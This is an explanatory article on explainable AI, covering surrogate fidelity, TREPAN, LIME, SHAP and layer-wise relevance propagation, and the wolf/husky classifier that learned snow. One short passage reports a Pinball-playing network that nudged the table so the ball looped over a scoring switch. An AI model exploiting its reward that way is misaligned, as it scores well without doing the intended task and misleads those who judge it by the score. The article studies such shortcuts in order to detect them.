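# Describing what a classifier has learned from samples of its explained predictions, and the snow-detector example

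## Local explanations, global explanations and why samples are used

Explainable AI is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to make the outputs of complex models understandable to people. Much of it deals with single outputs, such as why a model labelled a particular photograph "wolf" or turned down a particular loan applicant. Developers usually want to know what the model has learned as a whole, but nobody can read that off the millions of numbers inside a modern neural network. Instead, they can explain a sample of the model's predictions and use those explanations to build an approximate description of the model. The best-known result of this approach is the discovery that a classifier meant to tell wolves from huskies was responding to snow.

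### What accuracy leaves open

A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a photograph or an email, and returns one of a fixed set of labels, usually with a probability for each. Developers train it on correctly labelled examples instead of writing its rules by hand. During training, a learning procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs mostly match the labels. Developers also keep some labelled examples out of training, and the share of these that the trained classifier labels correctly is its held-out accuracy.

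Held-out accuracy measures how often a classifier is right, but not which features of the input made it right. The held-out examples normally come from the same collection as the training examples, so an accidental regularity in the collection appears in both. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) describe a classifier that distinguished newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% held-out accuracy. Explanations of its predictions pointed to words like "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which are unrelated to either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

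The researchers then removed many such features by hand, trained a second version, and tested both on web pages from other sources, 819 for each subject. The cleaned version was less accurate on the original held-out posts (88.6% against 94.0%) but more accurate on the web pages (69.0% against 57.3%, where guessing would give 50%). Anyone choosing by held-out accuracy would have deployed the version that did worse on the web pages.

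The intended concept is what the developer wanted the model to recognise, in this case the subject of a post. The learned concept is what the model's outputs depend on, in this case largely the words of message headers. A shortcut, such as "Posting", is a feature that the model uses and that predicts the label in the training data, but that is not part of the intended concept. Training can produce a shortcut without malfunctioning, because the shortcut does predict the labels in the data the developers supplied.

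### Explaining one output, explaining the model

A local explanation explains why a model gave its output on one input, usually by giving a weight to each part of that input. For a newsgroup post, it might be "atheism, mostly because of the word 'Posting', a little because of 'Host'". A global explanation describes how a model behaves over all the inputs its developers intend it for, for instance "posts with certain header words get the label atheism, whatever they discuss". Some models need no separate explanation. A small decision tree, a branching series of questions with a label at the end of each branch, is itself a global explanation of all its predictions, as *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) points out.

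A neural network cannot be read that way, so explanations of it often use a surrogate, a simple model fitted to imitate a complex one, either near one input or everywhere. For example, a ten-question decision tree that gives nearly the same answers as a network is a surrogate for it. Fidelity is how closely an explanation or surrogate reproduces the outputs of the model it describes. If the tree and the network agree on 94 out of 100 posts, the tree's fidelity on those 100 posts is 94%, even if some of the answers they agree on are wrong.

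Fidelity and accuracy can therefore differ. In *Faithful to What?* (2025), a linear surrogate closely matched a network that predicted medical insurance costs, with a fidelity score of 0.9186, but still predicted the costs themselves poorly. Fidelity is the relevant measure for describing a model, because a surrogate that corrected the network's mistakes would describe the network less accurately, even though it would predict costs better.

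### The direct route: one simple model for the whole network

The obvious way to explain a network globally is to fit one readable surrogate to the whole network. In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1996), Craven and Shavlik did this with TREPAN, an algorithm that builds a decision tree by querying the network. It first replaces the training examples' true labels with the network's labels. It then adds one question at a time, at a point in the tree that many inputs reach and where the tree's predictions still differ from the network's. Few real examples reach the deeper parts of the tree, so TREPAN generates artificial ones, labels them with the network, and uses at least 1,000 examples to choose each question. Craven and Shavlik limited the trees to 15 questions to keep them readable.

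They tried it on four tasks:

| Task | Input features | Network's accuracy | Tree's accuracy | Tree's fidelity to the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 13 | 84.5% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Promoter sequences in DNA | 57 | 90.6% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding regions in DNA | 64 | 94.1% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Congressional votes | 15 | 92.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

These are good numbers for such small trees, though on the promoter task the tree disagreed with the network on about one test example in seven. The networks were tiny by present standards, with a single hidden layer of at most 40 units. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 input values, and a reader would learn very little from a tree that splits on individual pixels. The method is still used. The worked example in *ReasonX* (2026) trains a network, collects the network's predicted labels, and fits a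 decision tree of depth three to those labels instead of the true ones.

The table also gives fidelity on a finite set of test examples, which is weaker than agreement over every possible input. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) places alternatives between these two standards. The same survey cites a result by Vidal and Schiffer (2020) that an algorithm can compile any model combining many decision trees into the smallest single tree that behaves identically, though that tree may still be too large to read.

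### Why fidelity costs simplicity

Craven and Shavlik already conceded that in some domains a faithful tree may have to be very large. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) writes the design problem as a sum to minimise, which in slightly simplified notation is

unfaithfulness(g) + λ × complexity(g),

where g is the surrogate and λ is the price its designer puts on each unit of complexity. A high λ gives a short surrogate that misses detail, and a low λ gives a faithful one that nobody can take in.

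Part of this trade-off is provable. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, measures a function's complexity by the length of the shortest program that computes it. By this measure, any explanation significantly simpler than the model must differ from it on at least one input. Otherwise the explanation would itself be a program that computes the model, shorter than the shortest possible one, which is a contradiction. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in the preprint *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, extend the result to systems with random outputs, such as language models. They prove that an AI system cannot operate in a complex environment, perform well, and have an explanation that is both short enough to understand and completely faithful.

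Both results concern perfect agreement. Rao's theorem requires only one input on which the explanation and the model differ, and that input may never occur in practice. So *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations* (2021) goes further than these proofs when it claims that a simple surrogate necessarily has low fidelity to a complex model. How much fidelity a short description loses depends on the function the network computes, and a network with millions of parameters can compute a simple one. Rao also proves that a simple function has an equally simple explanation with no error. This matters for finding shortcuts, because a classifier whose outputs depend almost entirely on one feature behaves much more simply than its parameter count suggests.

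### Right near one input, wrong elsewhere

The usual response to this trade-off is to explain the model only near one input. A very simple surrogate can be accurate there, but it may not be accurate farther away, as a small invented model shows.

The model's only input, x, is the amount of water a plant receives, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its output is the probability of the label "healthy". More water helps a dry plant but harms a soaked one, so the output is 2x up to x = 0.5 and 2 − 2x above that.

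For a dry plant at x = 0.2, the line 2x is a perfect local surrogate, and the local explanation is that water counts strongly in favour of "healthy". For a soaked plant at x = 0.8, the same line gives 1.6, which is not a valid probability, while the model gives 0.4. The line also gets the direction of water's effect wrong, since a little more water at 0.8 lowers the model's output.

Fitting one line to the whole range does not help. If the inputs are spread evenly, the best-fitting line is flat at 0.5, because the rise and the fall cancel. Its average error is 0.25, compared with 0.5 for the dry-plant line extended over the full range, so by that measure it is the more faithful global surrogate. But a flat line implies that water makes no difference, when water is the model's only input. *Context-Adaptive Inference* describes the general problem that a global surrogate can smooth away distinct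 regimes.

Ribeiro and colleagues state that local fidelity does not imply global fidelity, since a feature that matters near one input may not matter overall, and vice versa. They add that global fidelity would imply local fidelity. This is true if the surrogate model matches the classifier everywhere, but a surrogate that matches it only on average can be badly off near the input somebody cares about.

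Local explanations are still easier to make accurate than global ones. Rao shows that, for a given limit on complexity and with error measured at the worst point, the best local explanations are on average at least as accurate as the best global one. This is because the global explanation can always be used near each input, and a more accurate local one often exists.

### The indirect route: explain a sample, then combine

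In the plant example, two local explanations and the point where they meet describe the whole model exactly. The indirect route to a global explanation generalises this. *ExplainReduce* (Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki, 2025) gives the reasoning. Describing a complex model everywhere may require restating the function it computes, which defeats the purpose. Near a single input, a simple surrogate will often do if the function is reasonably smooth. Similar inputs also tend to have similar explanations, so a large collection of local explanations contains a lot of repetition.

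The procedure starts by choosing a set of inputs and explaining the model's output on each. After that there are several ways to proceed:

- Select a few explanations to stand for the rest. Ribeiro and colleagues choose as many as a person has the patience to read, and Seppäläinen and colleagues report that for many problems as few as five are enough to emulate the model faithfully.
- Score each feature by the weight it receives across all the explanations, which gives one ranking for the model.
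- Group similar explanations and describe each group.

In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) explained the individual predictions of tree-based models across entire medical datasets, including one that followed 14,407 people to model their risk of death. The combined explanations revealed subgroups with shared risk characteristics, and risk factors that were rare but had a large effect on the people who had them. A single average per feature would tend to hide these rare factors.

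Explaining every prediction is seldom possible. The photographs that a classifier might receive are practically unlimited, and even those on file can be too many. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues needed about ten minutes to explain one prediction of Google's Inception image network, and at that rate 1,000 photographs would take about a week. People can also read only a limited number of explanations.

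The resulting description is approximate in two respects. Each explanation only approximates the model near its own input, and the sample only stands in for all the inputs. A standard measure of local explanations, neighbourhood fidelity, contains both steps. In the notation of Li, Nagarajan and colleagues (2020), in *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability*, it is

NF(f, g) = average over inputs x of [ average over neighbours x′ of x of ( f(x′) − g_x(x′) )² ],

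where f is the model and g_x is the surrogate fitted around x. Despite its name it is an error, so lower is better. The inner average is the misfit around one input. The outer average runs over all the inputs the model will meet, and in practice a sample has to replace them.

The misfit can be serious for deep networks. LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, explains a prediction by fitting a small surrogate model around one input. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) tested different surrogates on five datasets while making the explained network more complex. Linear surrogates lost fidelity fastest. The fidelity of ordinary decision trees levelled off or declined once the network had two or three layers, while a more flexible kind of tree kept its fidelity. The paper concludes that linear models are fundamentally incapable of following such networks. That is too strong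 as a general statement, because the fit also depends on how wide a neighbourhood the linear model has to cover.

*Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (Carrillo, Cantú and Noriega, 2021) notes that a sample is a small fraction of the inputs that could occur, and that explanations vary with the sample selected. A sample of only dry plants would yield perfect local explanations that all agree, but lead to a false conclusion about the model. More explanations of dry plants would only make that conclusion look firmer. Even a sample that represents every kind of input does not fix lines that fit badly.

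There is a trade-off between the two errors for methods that fit all their local surrogates on one shared, finite set of examples. Li and colleagues bound the error of these methods on new inputs by the error on that set plus a penalty that grows as the neighbourhoods overlap less. Wider neighbourhoods make each local fit worse but help the surrogates generalise to unseen inputs.

*Context-Adaptive Inference* recommends reporting how the neighbourhoods were defined, what fraction of test cases have an acceptable local fit, and where local and global explanations disagree. For a finished summary, the corresponding figure is input coverage, the share of inputs that the summary describes within a stated error. If watering levels are spread evenly, the dry-plant line alone covers half the inputs with no error, and the two lines together cover all of them.

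## The wolf and husky classifier that responded to snow

In the wolf and husky experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether people could spot the shortcut used by an image classifier that they had deliberately built to fail. People looked at ten of its explained predictions and concluded that it was sorting photographs by whether they contained snow.

### How the researchers built it

The task was to tell wolves from Eskimo dogs, or huskies, in photographs. The researchers picked 20 training photographs by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did.

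The classifier fed values from Google's Inception network, which Google had already trained to recognise objects, into a logistic regression. The values came only from the network's first max-pooling layer, an early stage that records simple visual patterns, such as edges and patches of colour, at each position in the picture. The logistic regression multiplies each value by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Training on the 20 photographs set only these weights and left the Inception network unchanged, so the part that learned to rely on snow was a simple linear model. The early features probably made this easier to learn, since a white patch at the bottom of a picture is much closer to a simple colour pattern than a wolf's face is.

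The researchers then ran the classifier on 60 more photographs. It predicted "wolf" when there was snow, or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose. The researchers do not report how many of the 60 showed a husky on snow or a wolf without snow, although only those photographs can show whether the classifier was responding to snow or to wolves.

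### The test on 27 students

The subjects were 27 graduate students who had each taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. The researchers wanted people who already knew that a pattern in training data may not hold in other data.

Each student first saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions and no explanations. Eight predictions were right, but the classifier had labelled one husky on snow "wolf" and one wolf without snow "husky". The students said whether they trusted the algorithm to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations, which highlight the patches of an image that count most towards the label, and answered the same questions. Three independent evaluators read the students' reasoning to judge who had identified the snow.

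| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 (37%) | 3 of 27 (11%) |
| Named snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 (44%) | 25 of 27 (93%) |

The students who named snow were also much more certain of it the second time.

### Why "snow detector" is the better description

"Wolf detector" and "snow detector" are both very short global explanations of this classifier, and each implies an output for every photograph. The ten test photographs were balanced between the two animals, which gives the following count:

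| Photographs | Number | Classifier's output | Output of a wolf detector | Output of a snow detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf on snow | 4 | wolf | wolf | wolf |
| Husky without snow | 4 | husky | husky | husky |
| Husky on snow | 1 | wolf | husky | wolf |
| Wolf without snow | 1 | husky | wolf | husky |
| **Agreement with the classifier** | | | **8 of 10** | **10 of 10** |

On these photographs, the description "snow detector" has a fidelity of 100% and "wolf detector" has a fidelity of 80%. The 80% is also the classifier's accuracy, because a perfect wolf detector would always give the true label. Both of the classifier's mistakes match what a snow detector should output, such as "wolf" for a husky on snow.

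Both descriptions predict the same outputs for the eight ordinary photographs, so those photographs can't show which description is right. If all ten had followed the training pattern of wolves on snow and huskies without it, both descriptions would have predicted every output correctly, and the classifier would have looked flawless. A pure snow detector's accuracy on this task is the share of photographs that follow that pattern. It would fall to 50% in a collection where half the wolves and half the huskies stood on snow.

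Even if the description "snow" agrees with all ten examples, "light at the bottom" may fit them just as well. Distinguishing between snow and brightness takes further tests.

### What the students' answers can support

Because the researchers planted the fault, they could check the students' conclusions against a known answer. If they hadn't known what the classifier had learned, 25 people naming snow would have shown only that those people agreed. But the experiment doesn't show how often classifiers pick up such shortcuts by accident. It also had no sound classifier for comparison, so the fall in trust might partly reflect a general effect of seeing explanations.

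The sample is small, as Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge, but chance is unlikely to explain the rise from 12 to 25. Although they report totals, not how each student's answers changed, the totals imply that at most two students dropped the snow idea after seeing the explanations. If two did, 15 others must have adopted it. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 0.2% of the time. Chance could more easily explain the fall in trust, for which the corresponding figure is 1.6% if all the changes were from trust to distrust and about 9% if as many students as possible moved the other way.

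A more serious weakness is that the same students answered twice and there was no control group. The third question had already prompted every student to think about how the classifier worked, and then they saw the same photographs again. Some of the 15 who had missed the snow might have noticed it on a second look without any explanations, and the study can't separate the effect of a second look from the effect of LIME.

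Twelve students had guessed snow from the predictions without explanations. The task was fairly easy for people with their training, because there were only ten photographs and the two mistakes were conspicuous. Text can be harder. Ribeiro and colleagues cite earlier work by Groce and others in which people looked at many mistakes on the newsgroup data without noticing its serious problems.

The experiment is also weaker support for automatic summaries than its fame suggests. Ribeiro and colleagues proposed an algorithm for choosing which explained predictions to show, but left the question of how to apply it to images for future work. In this experiment they chose the ten test photographs themselves, including the two revealing ones, and the students did the summarising. The result therefore shows that people can get from a few well-chosen local explanations to a correct global one, but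 not that an algorithm would have chosen those photographs.

### A repetition with control groups

The closest repetition, *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021), fills several of these gaps. It used the same version of Inception and a similar biased set of husky and wolf photographs. Its 242 participants came from an online crowdworking platform, and each saw only one kind of explanation, or none. A control group saw highlights on visually striking parts of the picture that were unrelated to the model.

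They also replaced the question about trust with a harder test. Three times, participants studied five photographs with the model's predictions, then predicted the model's output on seven new ones without any explanation. The model got half the examples wrong, so anyone who answered by recognising the animals would do badly.

After the third round, participants who had seen no explanations correctly predicted the model's output 62.9% of the time, and the control group 61.4%. Participants scored 84.1% with Grad-CAM, which highlights image regions using the network's internal activity. They scored 78.1% with Occlusion, which covers parts of the image and records how the output changes, and 78.0% with SmoothGrad, which averages the output's sensitivity to each pixel over noisy copies of the image. Over the whole experiment, these three methods beat no explanation by a statistically reliable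 margin. Three other methods also scored higher than no explanation, but those differences were not statistically reliable.

This is better evidence than the original experiment that explanations help people understand a snow-based classifier, because a second look or extra effort cannot explain the difference between separate groups. Colin and colleagues did not test LIME. The most similar method they tested was occlusion, which also works by hiding parts of the picture.

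They also found that none of the six methods helped with photographs of kit foxes and red foxes, which the model often confused. They suggest this is because a highlight shows where the model is responding but not what it is responding to there. A highlighted fox ear, for example, could matter for its shape, size or colour. Snow is easier to identify from a highlight because it fills a region of its own and is easy to name.

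The task is still a standard test. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports a version with 84 participants in which the explanations consisted of visual concepts.

### Doubts about the highlighted snow

In *LIMEtree*, Sokol and Flach (2020) questioned whether the snowy background of the husky photograph was as important as Ribeiro and colleagues had suggested. LIME estimates the importance of a patch by hiding it, which in the version they examined means filling it with its own average colour. The average colour of snow is off-white, so hidden snow still looks like snow. The choice of fill colour can greatly change the prediction. When Sokol and Flach hid everything except one patch, a later Inception network gave "Eskimo dog" a probability of 77% with average-colour filling and 9% with black.

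This is a problem for LIME, but it only slightly weakens the snow result. Sokol and Flach tested a general-purpose network, whereas the original classifier had learned from 20 selected photographs. The flaw they describe would also tend to make snow look less important than it is, because the output would hardly change when the software "hid" the snow. The researchers had also put the correlation into the training set and seen the classifier's predictions follow it on 60 other photographs, so the case for snow does not depend on the highlights alone.

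People who use explanations to find shortcuts usually assume that a highlighted feature carries information about the label. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on deep learning models and concluded that explanations depend on how much a feature stands out rather than how informative it is. A large white area, such as snow, stands out in most photographs. There is independent evidence that snow mattered to the husky classifier, but for an unfamiliar classifier, highlighted snow should count as a hypothesis to test.

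The opposite error, missing a classifier's response to snow, is also possible. *Concept-Based Mechanistic Interpretability Using Structured Knowledge Graphs* (2025) includes a dataset of huskies and wolves and lists ten concepts for each animal, all describing the animal itself, such as yellow eyes, a long muzzle and white fur on the paws. An explanation limited to these concepts could not include snow, even if the classifier responded only to snow.

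### The phrase "snow detector" and the accident that never happened

The paper uses the phrase "bad classifier" and never "snow detector". *LIME*, the blog post that introduced the method in April 2016, does not mention the huskies. In the transcript of a November 2016 talk, Ribeiro and colleagues label the relevant bars of their results chart "Snow insight".

The phrase does appear as a punchline in Singh's undated talk slides, *Explaining Black-Box Machine Learning Predictions*. Singh first presents the classifier as a success with "Only 1 mistake!" and later writes, "We've built a great snow detector…" The slides simplify the experiment, since the classifier made two mistakes on the paper's ten photographs.

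Two 2017 accounts from Singh's university, UCI, make the planted fault sound like a discovery. UCI Applied Innovation covered a talk he gave on 12 July 2017 and reported that one of his students had made a wolf and dog classifier in a few hours that "seemed to work—at first". UCI's *Husky or wolf?* (2017) repeated this account in August. Neither mentions that the failure was intentional.

By then, people were already retelling the story as an accident. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* quotes an article of 9 June 2017 by Evgeniy Nikolaychuk, in which a neural network meant to tell dogs from wolves "learned incorrectly" and picked up grass and snow instead. The page contrasts this with the paper's statement that the researchers trained the bad classifier intentionally. It also notes a resemblance to a much older story about a military network that supposedly learned to recognise the weather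 or the time of day instead of tanks. That story exists in many contradictory versions, and the page's author could find no original source for it. The husky story has a source that anyone can check, but it has still changed in the retelling. Aveni's *Chihuahua or Muffin?*, a company blog post, puts the huskies on snow, dates the paper to 2017, and has the researchers discover the problem only when they look more closely.

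These changes affect what the example is evidence for. Ribeiro and colleagues knew about the snow before they showed anyone an explanation, and their experiment measured whether other people could find the fault. But *Explanation of Unintended Radiated Emission Classification via LIME* (2020), which applies LIME to stray signals from electronic devices, credits the method with showing that the wolf and dog classifier relied on the background.

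The newsgroup classifier in the same paper is the better example of a shortcut that nobody introduced on purpose. It relied on misleading header words that were already in a widely used public dataset, and Ribeiro and colleagues remark that many researchers had unwittingly published classifiers for that task that would not generalise.

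## Explaining one prediction

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, produced the highlighted patches in the husky experiment. It is "model-agnostic" because it only sends inputs to a model and records the outputs, so it works on a neural network, a random forest or a program whose code nobody can inspect.

### LIME step by step

Suppose that a model f has labelled a photograph x "wolf".

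1. **Split the input into interpretable components.** For a text these are usually the words. For a photograph they are superpixels, which a segmentation program finds by grouping neighbouring pixels that look alike. The model itself may work on something quite different, such as three colour values per pixel.
2. **Switch random subsets of the components off.** A list of ones and zeros, z′, records which components are on. Ribeiro and colleagues greyed out the superpixels they switched off, while the default today is to fill each one with its own average colour.
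3. **Query the model.** Each altered photograph z goes through the model, which returns a probability of "wolf", f(z). Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026), in *Inpainting Insights*, put the typical number of altered photographs at 1,000 per explanation.
4. **Weight the samples by closeness.** Altered photographs that keep most of the original count for more.
5. **Fit a sparse linear model** to the weighted results. Its coefficients are the attributions.

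Ribeiro and colleagues write the goal as finding the surrogate g that minimises

L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g),

where L measures how badly g imitates f near x, and Ω measures how complex g is. This is the trade-off between fidelity and simplicity again, now limited to the surroundings of one input. The weights come from an exponential kernel,

π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²),

where D is the distance between the original and the altered input. The untouched photograph has weight 1, and the weight falls towards 0 as more of the picture disappears. The kernel width σ sets how fast it falls. The misfit is a weighted squared loss,

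L = sum over all samples of π_x(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))².

Ribeiro and colleagues use Ω to set a hard limit. It adds no penalty to a surrogate with at most K non-zero attributions and rules out any surrogate with more. Finding the best K components exactly is intractable, so they first pick K with Lasso, a form of regression that sets weak coefficients to zero, and then fit the attributions of those K by least squares.

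LIME explains each label separately. For one photograph, Google's Inception network gave "electric guitar" a probability of 0.32, "acoustic guitar" 0.24 and "Labrador" 0.21, and Ribeiro and colleagues explained each label with ten patches of the image. The patches for "electric guitar" included the fretboard, which suggests why the network mistook an acoustic guitar for an electric one.

### A photograph with two components

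A small example shows what the fitting does. All its numbers are invented. The photograph has only two components, the snow and the animal's face, so there are four versions of it:

| Snow | Face | P(wolf) |
|---|---|---|
| hidden | hidden | 0.10 |
| visible | hidden | 0.80 |
| hidden | visible | 0.15 |
| visible | visible | 0.90 |

If all four versions count equally, the best-fitting linear surrogate is

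P(wolf) ≈ 0.0875 + 0.725 × snow + 0.075 × face,

where "snow" and "face" are 1 when visible and 0 when hidden. The local explanation is "wolf, almost entirely because of the snow", and it holds even if the animal is a wolf and the label is right.

The snow's attribution of 0.725 is an average, since revealing the snow raises the probability by 0.70 when the face is hidden and by 0.75 when it is visible. A linear surrogate assigns only one number to each component, so it is off by 0.0125 on each of the four outputs. It also needs a constant term, 0.0875, which the formula in the 2016 paper omits. Without a constant, the surrogate's output for the fully hidden photograph would be zero, and the attributions would be 0.783 for the snow and 0.133 for the face.

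### Shapley values

The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, is another way to divide the credit. Players join a team one at a time, and each adds some value on joining. That amount depends on who has already joined, so a player's Shapley value is the average over every possible order.

In the example the players are the snow and the face, which can be added in two orders. If the snow comes first, it raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.80, and the face then adds 0.10. If the face comes first, it adds 0.05, and the snow then adds 0.75. On average, the snow adds 0.725 and the face adds 0.075. These averages sum to 0.80, the difference between the probabilities for the full photograph and the fully hidden one.

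For p components, Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, give the general formula for component i as

φ_i = (1/p) × sum over sets S without i of [ v(S with i) − v(S) ] / C(p−1, |S|),

where v(S) is the output when only the components in S are present, and C(p−1, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, applies this to model predictions. In a table of numbers there is no patch to grey out, so an absent feature usually means averaging the output over the values that the feature could take.

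These Shapley values match the equal-weight LIME coefficients only because there are so few components. Suppose a model has three components and outputs 1 when all three are visible and 0 otherwise. A linear fit with equal weights gives each component a coefficient of 1/4, but each component's Shapley value is 1/3.

A different set of weights makes the linear fit reproduce Shapley values for any number of components. As Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, point out, the version of SHAP called KernelSHAP has the same form as LIME, without the penalty on complexity and with the kernel

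π(z′) = (d − 1) / [ C(d, k) × k × (d − k) ],

where d is the number of components and k the number left visible. For 20 components, a sample with one component hidden has a weight of 0.05, a sample with only one visible has the same weight, and a sample with half of them hidden has a weight of about one millionth. The weight is infinite for the full and the fully hidden photograph, so the surrogate must match both exactly.

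LIME's kernel favours only samples near the full photograph, and this moves the attributions. If D² is the number of hidden components, the two-component example gives:

| Weighting | Snow | Face |
|---|---|---|
| All four versions equal | 0.725 | 0.075 |
| Shapley values | 0.725 | 0.075 |
| LIME kernel, σ = 1 | 0.737 | 0.087 |
| LIME kernel, σ close to 0 | 0.750 | 0.100 |

With a very narrow kernel, each attribution becomes the drop in output from hiding only that component in the full photograph. Those drops sum to 0.85, more than the total rise of 0.80 from the hidden photograph to the full one, because the snow and the face reinforce each other slightly and both drops include that effect. Shapley values instead divide the total rise among the components.

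### Reading the network's interior

LIME and KernelSHAP treat the model as a closed box. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) uses the network's internal values instead. It starts with the output score and passes it back layer by layer until every pixel has a share. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, give the redistribution rule as

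R_i = sum over j of ( z_ij / sum over i of z_ij ) × R_j.

Here R_j is the relevance of neuron j, and z_ij is the contribution of neuron i, one layer below, to neuron j's activation. The rule divides each neuron's relevance among the neurons one layer below in proportion to their contributions. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixel scores add up to the output.

Suppose the output score is 0.90. Neuron A contributed 0.80 of it and neuron B contributed 0.10. Neuron A got three quarters of its activation from snow pixels and the rest from face pixels, so it passes 0.60 to the snow and 0.20 to the face. Neuron B got one fifth of its activation from the snow and four fifths from the face, so it passes 0.02 to the snow and 0.08 to the face. In total, the snow gets 0.62 and the face gets 0.28.

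LRP takes a single backward pass and needs no superpixels, fill colour or random samples. But the user must have access to the network's weights, and the rule must suit the type of model. The fixed total does not guarantee that the contributions are divided correctly, since 0.28 for the snow and 0.62 for the face would also add up to 0.90. Whether the division is right depends on how the rule defines a contribution.

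Lapuschkin and colleagues used LRP on a network that played the Atari game Pinball. After long training, the relevance maps highlighted a few high-scoring switches but not the flippers. The researchers watched the corresponding games and saw that the network nudged the table so that the ball rolled back and forth over one switch indefinitely. They also developed a way to group large numbers of relevance maps by similarity.

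### What the components rule out

An explanation can only distribute weight among the components it starts with. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". No set of superpixels can express "sepia-toned", because the tone belongs to the whole picture. If the software fills each hidden superpixel with its own average colour, the superpixel stays sepia, so the output hardly changes and every attribution is close to zero. If it fills them with grey, hiding each one removes a little of the tone, and the attributions spread over the whole picture. Adding a component that removes the tint from the whole photograph would solve the problem, but someone would first have to suspect that the tone mattered.

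Badly drawn components can also hide a shortcut that a classifier uses. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) applied LIME to a network that sorts scanned documents into types such as invoices and forms. The public dataset behind it, RVL-CDIP, has a known flaw in that identification codes printed on the pages help reveal the type. Superpixels often obscured the network's use of these codes, because the programs that create them group similar pixels and cut across lines of text. When the researchers instead used the boxes that text-recognition software draws around printed text, the codes showed up in the explanations.

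The explanation also depends on what replaces a hidden component. Sokol and Flach pointed out that a patch of snow filled with its average colour still looks like snow. Lindl and colleagues tried eight fill rules on a photograph of a band-aid, including black and the average colour of neighbouring patches. The band-aid itself did not rank as the most important patch under any of them. The outline of a filled patch can also reveal what it contained.

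Lindl and colleagues instead used a second neural network to fill the hidden patches with a plausible background. This method ranked the band-aid first. But the second network could restore a hidden object from traces left at its edges, as it did with three rose hips, so they had to enlarge the hidden area by a few pixels. Snow looks like a hard case for this method, because the most plausible filling for a hole in a snowfield is more snow, which would barely change the classifier's output.

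### A check against known features

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on models simple enough to read, because a complex network has no known correct explanation to compare against. They trained sparse logistic regressions and decision trees to label reviews of books and DVDs as positive or negative, and limited each model to at most ten words per review. They measured recall, the share of those words that appeared in LIME's ten-word explanations. Average recall was above 90% for both kinds of model on both sets of reviews.

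A simpler method that removes one word at a time did much worse on the decision trees, because removing a single word often leaves a tree's output unchanged. This is a good reason to hide several components at once, as LIME does.

The result is encouraging but narrow. Recall doesn't penalize irrelevant words, so if a model used six words for a review, a ten-word explanation could have perfect recall and still list four irrelevant ones. It also doesn't measure whether the size and sign of the attributions are right. The components were the same words that the models used, so nothing like the sepia problem could arise.

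Akhavan Rahnama (2023), in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*, defends this kind of test as the most reasonable one available. When an explanation of a black-box model looks wrong, the explanation may be at fault, or the model may really behave that way. If the model's weights are readable, we can check which is the case. He adds that a method that succeeds on such models may still fail on the black-box models that people need explained.

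### Why two runs can disagree

LIME hides random subsets, so two runs on the same photograph can produce different explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues called the method fairly robust to this noise because it weights the samples by their closeness to the original. But Tan and colleagues concluded that the weighting is a main cause of the noise when the kernel is narrow.

Researchers explained the predictions for 100 photographs ten times each, changing only the random seed, the number that determines which patches the software hides. For each pair of runs, they compared the 20 highest-ranked patches using the Jaccard index, which is the number of patches on both lists divided by the number on at least one. At LIME's default kernel width for images, 0.25, the index was about 0.4 even with more than 2,000 samples, which means that two lists of 20 shared only about 11 patches.

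An example with 20 superpixels, each hidden with probability one half, illustrates their explanation. Most samples hide about ten superpixels, and the kernel gives each of these samples a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰. Even a sample with one hidden superpixel has a weight of only about 10⁻⁷, and only two samples in 100,000 hide one superpixel or none. The weighted loss therefore contains almost no information.

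LIME's usual software also adds a ridge penalty, the sum of the squared attributions, which pulls all of them towards zero. When the loss is tiny, the penalty outweighs it. In the two-component example, the snow's attribution drops from 0.75 to about 0.00002 with 1,000 samples spread evenly over the four versions, a kernel width of 0.25, and a penalty of strength 1 that does not apply to the constant. With 20 patches and attributions this small, chance can determine the ranking.

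How bad this gets depends on the distance measure and the sampling scheme, which users rarely see. The weights above assume that D² counts the hidden patches. Cosine distance, which Ribeiro and colleagues suggest for text, cannot exceed 1 here, and with it a photograph with half of its 20 patches hidden would keep a weight of about 0.25 at the same kernel width. The method in the 2016 paper first draws the number of visible components at random, so roughly one sample in ten would hide at most one patch.

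Tan and colleagues' remedy, GLIME, accounts for closeness when it draws samples instead of when it weights them. One variant keeps each patch with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−1/σ²)) and then weights all samples equally. It converges to the same attributions as LIME, and in their tests it was stable with 200 to 400 samples. They also prove a much smaller bound on the number of samples it needs than the bound for LIME. Because both bounds give only a sufficient number of samples, they do not prove that LIME needs more, and the experiments are better evidence for that.

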